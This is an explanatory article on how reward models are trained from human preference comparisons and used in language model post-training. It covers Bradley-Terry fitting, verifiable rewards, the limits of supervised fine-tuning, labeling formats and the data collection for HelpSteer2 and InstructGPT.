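# Preference data and reward models for ranking language model responses

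## What a reward model does

A reward model takes a request to a language model and one possible answer, and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers usually train it on human judgments about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to steer a language model toward answers that people would choose. This is part of post-training, the stage after a language model's first long training on text from the web and other sources.

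A *prompt* is the text a user sends, and a *response* is the text the model returns. The language model that generates the responses is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ and generates a response by sampling from that distribution. Ten samples for the same prompt can give ten different texts, some better than others.

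The reward model, $r(x, y)$, maps a prompt and a whole response to a single score. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, in which engineers take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text at its last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. The number has no unit. Adding 5 to every score would leave every ranking unchanged, so only the *score gap*, the difference between two responses to the same prompt, carries information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that judgments between pairs can reveal only these differences.

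### The usual order of work

The standard sequence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). This OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, labelers, the people who supply the human judgments, write good responses to a set of prompts. Engineers use these *demonstrations* for *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the pretrained model to raise the probability of the demonstrations, token by token. The resulting policy attempts to answer a question, whereas a raw pretrained model may just as easily continue it with more questions, and ranking such responses would be of little use.

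The fine-tuned policy then generates several responses to each prompt, and labelers mark which they prefer. A *comparison* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Engineers fit the reward model to many thousands of comparisons so that the responses labelers chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The standard fitting method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the wider the gap between two scores, the larger the share of labelers who will prefer the higher-scoring response. The team can then use the scores to improve the policy and repeat the process with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

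Scores have three main uses:

- **Choosing among samples.** The policy writes N responses to a prompt and the user receives only the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N.
- **Filtering data.** Developers score a large pool of candidate training examples and discard the low scorers before fine-tuning on the rest.
- **Rewarding a policy.** In reinforcement learning the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

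When the reward model comes from human judgments, the last of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual objective, as Liu and colleagues write it with slightly different symbols, is to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference can produce high-scoring responses that no labeler would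 have picked.

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and requires generating N responses to every prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to follow the reward model's preferences, so only one response is needed at the time of use, but the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Some tasks don't need a learned score. If a prompt asks for 17 × 24, a program can look for 408 at the end of the response. If it asks for a function that sorts a list, a program can run the function on test lists. The reward is then 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

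*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on reinforcement learning after pretraining, gives several good reasons to use a check of this kind where one exists: a program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and doesn't respond to flattery. A learned reward model is only an approximation, and a policy in training can learn to exploit its errors. The handbook recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made verifiable and that learned rewards are worth using there despite their drawbacks.

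Many requests to language models are open-ended. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts in their comparison data by type. Requests to generate text, such as a short story, made up 45.6%, and brainstorming made up 11.2%. Classification, extraction, and questions about a supplied text, the types most likely to have one right answer, made up 8.0% in total. The prompts came from customers testing early versions of InstructGPT before coding agents were widely used, so the share of requests with checkable answers is probably larger today.

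The two kinds of task are also harder to separate than the arithmetic example suggests. A correct answer in physics can be written in many notations, and a simple matching program will reject some of them. The Chinese company StepFun, in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), describes using fixed rules to check logic, code and instruction following, but a language model to check answers in science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, results were on average 2.0% better with the language model checker than with a standard math-checking program. Even a perfect check of the final answer ignores the explanation, so a correct sum earns a 1 whether its explanation is clear or muddled.

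### Four responses to one prompt

Take the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and four responses to it.

| | Response | Character |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sunlight looks white, but it is really lots of colors mixed together. When it travels through the air, the blue part bounces around much more than the red part. So blue light comes at you from all over the sky. | Accurate and clear |
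| B | White light from the sun has every color of the rainbow hidden in it. Tiny bits of air knock the blue light in all directions and let most of the red go straight past. Wherever you look up, some of that blue lands in your eyes. | Equally good, in other words |
| C | Molecules far smaller than the wavelength of visible light scatter it elastically, with an intensity inversely proportional to the fourth power of wavelength, which weights diffuse skylight toward the short end of the spectrum. | Accurate but full of jargon |
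| D | The sky works like a giant mirror. Oceans cover most of our planet, and the air high above them reflects their blue color back down to us, even if you live far from the sea. | Fluent and false |

No simple program will sort these responses correctly. A program that searched for the word "wavelength" would accept C and reject A and B. One that compared each response word for word with a stored reference answer would accept whichever of A and B was stored and reject the other.

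A good reward model would give A and B nearly the same score and put both well above C and D. C is true but of no use to the child, while D is easy to follow but teaches something wrong. Which of them should score higher depends on what the developers want and what they told the labelers to value. The labelers' knowledge also matters, since someone who half remembers the mirror story from school might pick D over C, or even over A. Apart from the labels, the reward model's only source of information about the physics of the sky is its pretraining, and its training rewards agreement with the labels even when they are wrong.

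### Origins

The statistical core dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. In their model, each item has a hidden strength, and the stronger of two items wins more often. From around 2000, search engine researchers developed a related method called *learning to rank*, in which they trained functions to score web pages for a query, often from evidence that one page should rank above another. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons in deep reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the agent. Other researchers applied the method to language, first for continuing a text in a given style and then, in a 2020 study by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, for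 summarization. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the whole range of instructions that customers sent. Labelers preferred the responses of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training.

### Reward models beside checkable rewards

In InstructGPT, the learned reward model scored every response in the reinforcement learning stage. By 2026, checkable rewards had replaced much of this scoring, especially in mathematics and code, and learned scores were used for the rest.

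StepFun's pipeline divides scoring in a fairly typical way, with checkers for mathematics and code and a reward model for preference tasks. The company first trains specialist versions of its model in seven areas, one of which is human preference, and then merges what they have learned into a single model. For preference tasks, *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons in writing about a response before scoring it. The reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and returns its confidence that the new one would win. Its training data are still pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, and its loss function resembles the one for ordinary reward models. Preference tasks are a substantial part of the training. Each round of sampling draws 4,096 responses for them (512 prompts, eight responses each) and the same number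 for reasoning tasks (256 prompts, sixteen each), although these batch sizes do not show how many rounds each kind of task receives.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has moved further from the 2022 design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself serves as a generative reward model and evaluates responses against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its evaluations and its own responses. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

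In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested on a small scale whether training still needs a learned score. Their main runs, shown in the table below, all started from the open model Qwen3-4B-Base; they also applied the recipe to Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They kept the optimizer and the number of prompts (5,000) fixed, and varied the sources of the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier with access to the correct answer or a reward model without it.

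| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

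MATH500 and AIME measure the percentage of competition problems the trained model solves. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the percentage of open-ended prompts on which a language model judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's.

The choice of reward made little difference on the mathematics benchmarks, except that the verifier did slightly better on AIME, which has the hardest problems. Training on chat prompts with a reward model that was never given a correct answer raised MATH500 scores almost as much as checking the answers did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode something about correctness. The choice mattered much more on the open-ended benchmarks. Training with a verifier did help there, probably in part because the starting model was so poor at conversation, but it reached only 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, against 61.2 for chat prompts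 with a reward model. More checkable data did not close the gap. An existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored 30.3.

The judge is a weak point in this comparison because it is a language model and may share the reward model's bias toward superficial features, most obviously length and heavy formatting. The gap persisted on a version of Arena-Hard that discounts both (77.0 against 62.8), which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out subtler shared biases. The runs were also short, at 60 rounds of updates on a small model. Commercial training lasts much longer, which gives a policy more time to exploit the reward model's errors, so the near tie in mathematics may not hold there.

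The same study tried StepFun's division of labor, using a verifier for the mathematics half and a reward model for the chat half. This scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Using the reward model for both halves scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2.

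## Why example answers cannot rank acceptable responses

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of demonstrations, so careful demonstrations might seem enough to teach a policy which responses are better. The loss function shows why they fall short. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) = -\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

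Each term in the sum is the negative log of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstration's next token. The terms add up to the negative log of the probability of the whole demonstration, and no other response appears in the formula.

### One demonstration

Suppose that the four explanations of the blue sky are the only possible responses, and that A (accurate and clear) is the demonstration. Here are two policies:

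| | A (good) | B (equally good) | C (full of jargon) | D (false) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Policy 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

Policy 1 always gives the child a good explanation, while Policy 2 gives a false one six times out of ten. Both have a loss of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ because each gives the example answer with probability 0.4.

Training doesn't separate B from D either. If the policy had one adjustable number for each response, gradient descent would lower the number for every response except A, in proportion to that response's current probability. B at a probability of 0.6 would be lowered by exactly as much as D at 0.6. *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* (Chun and Russakovsky, 2026) describes this effect in models that answer questions about images, where training on a single reference answer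 takes probability away from other valid answers missing from the dataset.

In conversation, several different replies are often acceptable. In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) had five language models each reply to the same 500 short dialogues. In one dialogue, a speaker starts to say where an airline is offering a honeymoon package, and the five replies contain different guesses (the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii), all of which fit. If the Hawaii reply were the only demonstration, the loss would not favor the other four over nonsense.

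A real policy shares parameters across responses instead of having a separate number for each, so raising the probability of A also raises the probability of texts that resemble it, probably including B. This is why fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations also helps with other prompts. But resemblance is a poor measure of quality. D also resembles A, with its short sentences about light and color addressed to a child, while C is true but looks quite different.

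### Many demonstrations

Collecting more demonstrations of the same prompt solves a different problem. Suppose 100 people answer it, and 30 write something like A, 20 like B, 10 like C and 40 like D. If $q_k$ is the share of writers who give an answer of kind $k$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log \pi_k,$$

which is lowest when the policy's probabilities $\pi_k$ equal the shares $q_k$. The best possible policy by this measure tells the false mirror story 40% of the time. Its average loss is 1.28. A policy that cut D to 0.04 and moved the difference to A would be far more useful, but its loss would be 1.96. A policy that never gave answer D would have an infinite loss.

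With more writers, the policy better estimates how often people write each kind of answer. This frequency can correlate with quality, especially if the writers are experts, but the loss doesn't require it to.

The probability of one particular text is an even worse guide to quality. The probability of a good explanation of the blue sky is divided among thousands of possible wordings, while the probability of a stock phrase can be concentrated on one. Probability also tends to fall with length. If every token has probability 0.5, a 40-token response is about a thousand times less probable than a 30-token one.

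### Three causes of the mismatch

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives three reasons why maximizing the probability of human-written text doesn't maximize quality.

- **Grave and trivial errors look alike.** Inventing a fact and picking a different synonym both put probability on a token that the demonstration doesn't contain. The loss depends only on how much probability the policy gave to the right token, so a harmless synonym can cost more than a wrong name.
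- **Poor demonstrations count too.** The policy lowers its loss by putting probability on every demonstration, including the careless ones, as with the 40 writers of D.
- **Sampling differs from training.** During training, the policy predicts each token after a stretch of human text. When it writes a response, it continues its own text. An early mistake can lead it into a passage unlike any demonstration, where its next predictions are less reliable.

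Developers can reduce some of the damage by changing how they sample, for example by searching for a response with a high overall probability. Stiennon and colleagues note that this often improves quality but can cause repetition.

Comparisons address all three causes to some extent. A labeler can reject a summary for one invented fact and overlook an odd word choice. Labelers can also rank a poor response below a better one. Because they read whole responses that a policy wrote by itself, their judgments cover the mistakes that build up during sampling.

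### Log probability as a ranking

If the fine-tuned policy gave better responses higher probability, it could rank them without a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They took pairs of summaries from the same policy, so that neither came from a better model, and checked how often log probability and a reward model each picked the summary that a labeler preferred. The log probabilities below come from a supervised model, and both it and the reward model have 6.7 billion parameters.

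| Policy that wrote both summaries | Higher log probability | Reward model | Another labeler | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 62% | 71% | 69% | 54% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | 54% | 70% | 71% | 57% |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 47% | 62% | 60% | 56% |

Log probability helped somewhat in predicting which of the weakest policy's summaries labelers would prefer. On summaries from the policy trained with feedback, its agreement with labelers was indistinguishable from chance, given a standard error of about two percentage points, and picking the longer summary worked better. The reward model still agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. Taking log probabilities from a larger supervised model didn't reliably improve agreement.

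Length explains part of the failure. Log probability was higher for the shorter summary in 70% to 74% of pairs, while labelers slightly preferred the longer one. A fairer test might have corrected for length. The reward model also had an advantage because it was trained on comparisons from the same project. Still, the test shows that a model trained on over 100,000 human-written summaries can be almost useless for choosing between two decent summaries, a choice developers need to make once a policy is reasonably good.

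### Imitation and preference modeling across tasks

A broader comparison came from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on pairs of a better and a worse text. One group of models learned by imitation, using the supervised loss on the better text alone. The other group learned to give each text a score $r$, using the loss

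$$L_{\text{PM}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right).$$

Here the formula includes the worse text as well. The loss is 0.69 when both texts have the same score and 0.13 when the better one scores 2 points higher.

The researchers then gave both groups new pairs or sets of samples and measured how accurately they picked the better text. The imitation models picked the text with the higher average log probability per token. Averaging removed much of the disadvantage for long texts and improved the models' accuracy considerably.

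| Task | Question | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (from Stiennon and colleagues) | Which summary did the labeler prefer? | Ranked | Preference modeling far better |
| HellaSwag | Which ending makes the most sense? | Ranked | Preference modeling far better |
| Utilitarianism | Which situation is more pleasant? | Ranked | Preference modeling clearly better |
| Code correctness | Does the function pass its tests? | Binary | About the same |
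| Lambada | Is this the right completion of the passage? | Binary | About the same |
| Four other ethics tasks | Is this judgment or description right? | Binary | About the same |

The advantage on ranked tasks also tended to grow with model size.

In their most detailed experiment, on code, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, threw away the original code, and had models write eight new versions of each. They trained imitation models on the versions that passed, and preference models on pairs in which one version passed and the other failed. Then they generated 100 versions of each function in a held-out set and checked whether the version each model ranked highest passed. The two methods did about equally well. In some runs, the preference model's top choice became less likely to pass as it had more versions to choose from, because a larger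 pool contains more failures that happen to score well.

Askell and colleagues explain the difference between ranked and binary tasks by pointing out that, to use imitation on a ranked task, developers must train either on only the very best texts, which leaves little data, or on many mediocre ones. For example, suppose a policy writes explanations like C 80% of the time and explanations like A 20% of the time, and labelers always prefer A to C. Of random pairs, 64% contain two Cs, 32% contain one of each, and 4% contain two As, so the winners are 64% C and 36% A. A model that imitates the winners will still give C more probability than A, even though labelers preferred A in every mixed pair. A preference model can learn from the mixed pairs that A should score higher.

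How often a response wins depends on both its quality and how often it appears. A model needs the losers as well as the winners to separate these two factors. The code task did not require this separation because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect function, so a model that imitated the winners learned only from correct code.

HellaSwag fits this explanation less well, because each question has one ending marked as best. Askell and colleagues mention that the dataset contains model-written text, which may have helped the preference model there. A preference model can learn to recognize such text from the losing endings, while an imitation model is trained only on the winning ones.

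There are other reasons for caution. The code models had already seen a lot of Python, and Lambada closely resembles ordinary language model training, so imitation was unusually strong on both. The researchers point out that an earlier experiment on mathematics, with far less training data, had found a larger benefit from training a model to judge solutions. The line between the types is also blurry, since code that passes a test can still vary in quality. Finally, the experiment measured how well models rank texts, and a model that ranks badly might still write well.

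### Is judging easier than writing?

Another argument for comparisons is practical. Lambert argues strongly in *Lecture 8* that judging is much easier than writing, and that a person or model unable to produce a good answer can often still pick the better of two. Lambert's example is two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers can choose a favorite, but few could write a better one.

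Researchers call this the *generation-verification gap*. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines a model as having this gap if, when it writes N responses and picks one, the expected quality of its pick is higher than that of a single response. In creative writing, the gap grew with N for both models tested, and Qwen3-8B had a larger gap than the smaller Qwen3-4B at every N.

A judge doesn't have to be very good to be useful. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. Choosing the best of N responses by those scores gives $\rho$ times the improvement a perfect judge would give. With four responses of normally distributed quality, a perfect judge's choice is on average 1.03 standard deviations better than a random pick, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gives about half that improvement.

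Judging responses may also be easier to learn than writing them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used the same human comparisons to train summarization policies in two ways. The first method trained the policy directly on the comparisons. The second fitted a reward model to them, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and trained the policy on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The second method produced better summaries. This is puzzling because it used no additional human judgments, and the researchers prove that both methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions.

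They tested several explanations and found the least evidence against the idea that the rule for recognizing a good summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, and so takes less data to learn. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries nearly as well as one the policy's size, and a much larger reward model did no better.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) complicates this explanation. Scores computed from a language model's own probabilities tend to generalize worse than scores from a reward model with a separate output layer. The paper proves that a language model used this way doesn't have to learn to write good responses before it can recognize them, so the difficulty of writing can't by itself explain the gap. The model can score correct responses above incorrect ones while its probability of writing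 a correct response grows by no more than a constant factor. If that probability starts at one in a billion and doubles, the model can recognize a correct response but will almost never write one. The paper's experiment used routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, which are easy to check and hard to find.

Judging can also be hard. For *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently compared the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on only 60% of them, compared with 80% of pairs from a helpfulness task. Labels with 60% agreement are noisy, though some of the disagreement may come from pairs with no real difference in quality. Fluent but false responses like D are a more serious problem. A labeler might need ten minutes of reading to find the error, and an expert could write a correct explanation in less time. *Proof-Carrying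 Cognition* argues that judges that are accurate, hard to exploit and need few resources exist only in formal domains, such as games, computer programs and machine-checked proofs.

The claim is therefore most convincing for qualities readers can judge from the text itself, such as clarity, tone and relevance, and least convincing for long factual answers.

### Demonstrations and comparisons on the same budget

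Neither the log-probability test nor the Anthropic experiment shows that comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours on comparisons, while their demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They acknowledge that a fair test would have spent a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, but they considered this too expensive.

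In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran a test of this kind, with more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons, and measured the results in summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. They trained on the comparisons directly, without a reward model.

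- **Below 1,000 examples,** spending everything on demonstrations worked best.
- **With larger budgets,** a mixture worked best, often with most of the budget going to comparisons. In three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations matched 20,000 examples with three quarters demonstrations.
- **Without any demonstrations,** results were poor, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and comparisons alone didn't teach it to work step by step in the required format. Spending even a tenth of the budget or less on demonstrations fixed most of this.

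These results are based on the assumption that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Published prices suggest that this is roughly right for human data. Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. When they used GPT-4o to produce both, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a comparison. They also simulated cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone, which fits the weak results for binary tasks in the Anthropic experiment.

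However, some of the benefit in this test may have come from better examples rather than from the judgments. A comparison contains two complete responses, and the preferred one may be better than the available demonstrations. In the summarization task, the demonstrations were again the Reddit users' own summaries, while the comparisons included model-written summaries from the Stiennon project.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately and found that the quality of the preferred responses dominated the results. It also gives a mathematical argument that direct preference optimization (DPO) is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses when those responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model being trained. Well-chosen demonstrations do carry information about quality, but someone has to choose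 them, and in this study a reward model supplied the quality ratings.

A cheaper idea is to skip the judging and treat every demonstration as the winner against a response from the policy. Swamy and colleagues show that a simple version of this adds nothing. On average, its updates are identical to those of supervised fine-tuning, because the terms for the policy's own responses cancel out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

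The proof covers only a linear version of the loss, so other versions may behave differently.

The clearest evidence that preference judgments add information comes from pairs in which both responses are poor. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on pairs written by weaker models. In one run, the preferred responses came from a model that scored 11.4 points lower on average, yet training raised the larger model's average score by 2.1 points. In another, preferred responses from a model that was worse at grade-school mathematics improved the larger model's accuracy on it by 5.5 points. Imitating a weaker model would be unlikely to produce these gains, so the useful information was in the difference between the two responses.

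More recent results suggest that the advantage of demonstrations on small budgets depends on the data. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned models on the preferred responses and then on the comparisons, at an estimated cost of $1.30 per human comparison. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human summary data, its win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 comparisons, recovered to 42% after 6,000, and reached 53% after 12,000. The researchers suggest that a small dataset can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The experiment doesn't show which of the two training stages caused the drop.

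Both budget studies trained policies directly on a fixed set of comparisons. A reward model can score new responses after labeling ends, and the results of Swamy and colleagues suggest that this produces a better policy from the same judgments. A budget test that included a reward model might therefore show a larger advantage for comparisons, provided the policy didn't learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

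## How comparisons are collected

Every step in collecting comparisons, from choosing the prompts to discarding doubtful labels, changes what the reward model can learn.

### From prompt to stored label

**Prompts.** A reward model is most reliable on prompts like those in its training data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA chose prompts for an open dataset of the same name. More than 95% came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. The team sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, which gives rare topics more weight than they have in real use. It also gave the most complex prompts double weight. Because the labelers weren't programmers, the team removed prompts containing code, so the dataset contains little information about what makes code good.

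**Responses.** The two responses can come from one model or from two. The OpenAI summarization data released by Stiennon and colleagues contains both kinds of pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 81 sources of summaries in that data, including human writers and models of several sizes and stages of training. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA always paired responses from two different sources, and used models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, trained in several ways. Responses from different models tend to differ more, which makes the choice easier and brings a wider range of quality into the data. But in best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the reward model has to rank responses from a single policy, which are often much alike. Sampling also matters, because a policy that writes nearly the same text every time gives the labeler little to choose between.

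The labeler sees the prompt and the responses, usually without knowing which model wrote each one. Teams often randomize the order of the responses, because both human and language model labelers can favor a response for its position.

**Labeling and filtering.** Suppose a project includes the blue-sky prompt, with A (accurate and clear) as Response 1 and D (the false mirror story) as Response 2. It follows the rules NVIDIA used to add comparisons to its dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). Three to five people independently label the pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. Four labelers give −3, −2, −2 and 2, the last from someone who half remembers the mirror story. The researchers keep the three labels closest to one another, discard the 2, and round the average of the rest to −2.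 For training, A becomes the chosen response and D the rejected one.

If the pair had been A and B, which are equally good, the labels might have been −1, −1 and 1. Their average rounds to 0, so the researchers would have left the pair out of training. In the real project, they dropped 10% of pairs because even the three closest labels were more than two points apart, then 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. The remaining labels are cleaner, but they give a reward model few examples of responses that are close in quality.

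### Forms of question

| Form | What the labeler does | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Picks the better response | Direction only |
| Ranking | Puts several responses in order | Many comparisons per prompt, which overlap |
| Graded preference | Picks one and states how much better it is | Direction and strength |
| Choice with ties | Picks one or marks them as equal | Direction, with close pairs marked |
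| Separate ratings | Scores each response, for example from 1 to 5 | A level for each response, but small differences vanish |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or rejects one response | One bit, often with no second response to the same prompt |

Ranking saves labor because an ordering of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. But the comparisons aren't independent. If a labeler misreads one of nine responses, up to eight comparisons can be wrong. Ranking is also harder work. To reduce the mental load, NVIDIA went from four responses per prompt in its first HelpSteer dataset to two in HelpSteer2.

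Developers disagree about whether to allow ties. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts the five-point scale of the public leaderboard LMArena, which has a tie in the middle, with an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which forces a choice. The HelpSteer2-Preference team also forbade ties, to discourage labelers from avoiding a decision and make them look harder for small differences. But when the responses seem equally good, a forced choice is close to a coin flip. With several labelers per pair, these random choices tend to cancel out, but with only one, a random choice is recorded as a real preference.

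Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are easy to add to a product, but the votes are hard to compare. A thumbs-up on an easy question and a thumbs-down on a hard one don't show which response was better written. Some training methods accept these votes directly, but Lambert reports that nearly all developers train on pairs with one chosen and one rejected response, and keep ratings as supplementary information.

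### Comparing and rating

The HelpSteer2-Preference labelers rated both responses from 1 to 5 before comparing them, so the two methods can be checked against each other on the same pairs. The preferences had a 0.90 correlation with the differences in helpfulness ratings, perhaps partly because the same people had just given the ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labelers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point rating misses these differences, though a finer scale might catch some of them.

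Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a more controlled test using expert judgments of beauty. They studied images, so the results may not carry over fully to text. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings per category. Each expert rated the paintings in one category from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of them, on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. The researchers then turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

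The comparisons used 45,900 judgments and the ratings only 3,750, but the comparisons' advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments. Ratings were better at fixing an absolute level. Zhao and colleagues converted the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 by two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by 0.28 points on average, or 0.16 when paintings with consistent ratings served as fixed points. The absolute level matters little for ranking responses to one prompt, which requires only the differences between scores, but it matters more when developers filter data by applying one cutoff to scores from many prompts.

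Language models may agree with human preferences more often when they rate each response separately than when they compare two responses directly. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested both methods with Llama-3.1-405B as the labeler. When the model rated responses separately, it agreed with human preferences on 79% of summaries, 74% of helpfulness pairs and 82% of harmlessness pairs. When it compared them directly, the figures were 73%, 68% and 60%. The comparison figures average over both orders of the responses, so favoring one position lowers a model's agreement.

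### InstructGPT: ranked lists from 40 contractors

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write the first prompts because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on the uses that people described when applying for access to OpenAI's service. Once an early InstructGPT was running, customers' prompts replaced most of these. The final training set for the reward model had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of them from customers. The researchers removed prompts with long identical openings, filtered out personal information and took at most 200 prompts from each user so that no single customer could dominate the data.

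About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, labeled the data for InstructGPT. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also stated which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement. Selecting for agreement makes labels more consistent but also pulls the reward model toward the researchers' judgments. As a partial check, the researchers hired a second group without the test, and it preferred InstructGPT's responses at about the same rate as the first group.

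Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. If no responses tied, the 33,207 prompts would give about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Most responses came from supervised policies, and some from policies already trained with a reward model. The labelers hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear.

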